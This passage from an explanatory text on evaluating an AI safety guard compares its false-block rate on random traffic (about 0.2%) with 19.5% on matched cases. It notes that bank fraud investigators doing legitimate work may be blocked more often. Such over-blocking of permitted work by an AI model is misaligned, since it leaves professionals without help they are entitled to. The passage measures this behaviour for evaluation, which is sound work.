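If the developer also wants to state how often something happens in use, it needs a second test on a random sample of traffic. Suppose the guard checks 10,000 randomly chosen messages and blocks 20 of them, and reviewers find that all 20 are harmless. Since nearly every message in ordinary traffic is harmless, the false-block rate there is about 0.2% (95% interval 0.12% to 0.31%), roughly a hundredth of the 19.5% on matched cases. The lower rate estimates how often the guard interrupts ordinary users. The 19.5% rate suggests that people who work on fraud every day, such as bank investigators, may be blocked more often, because their requests resemble the matched cases much more closely.

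The same sample would contain too few harmful requests to measure the miss rate. The developer should not claim from the 3% miss rate on the challenge set that one fraud request in 33 gets through until it has estimated the miss rate from a stratified sample of traffic.
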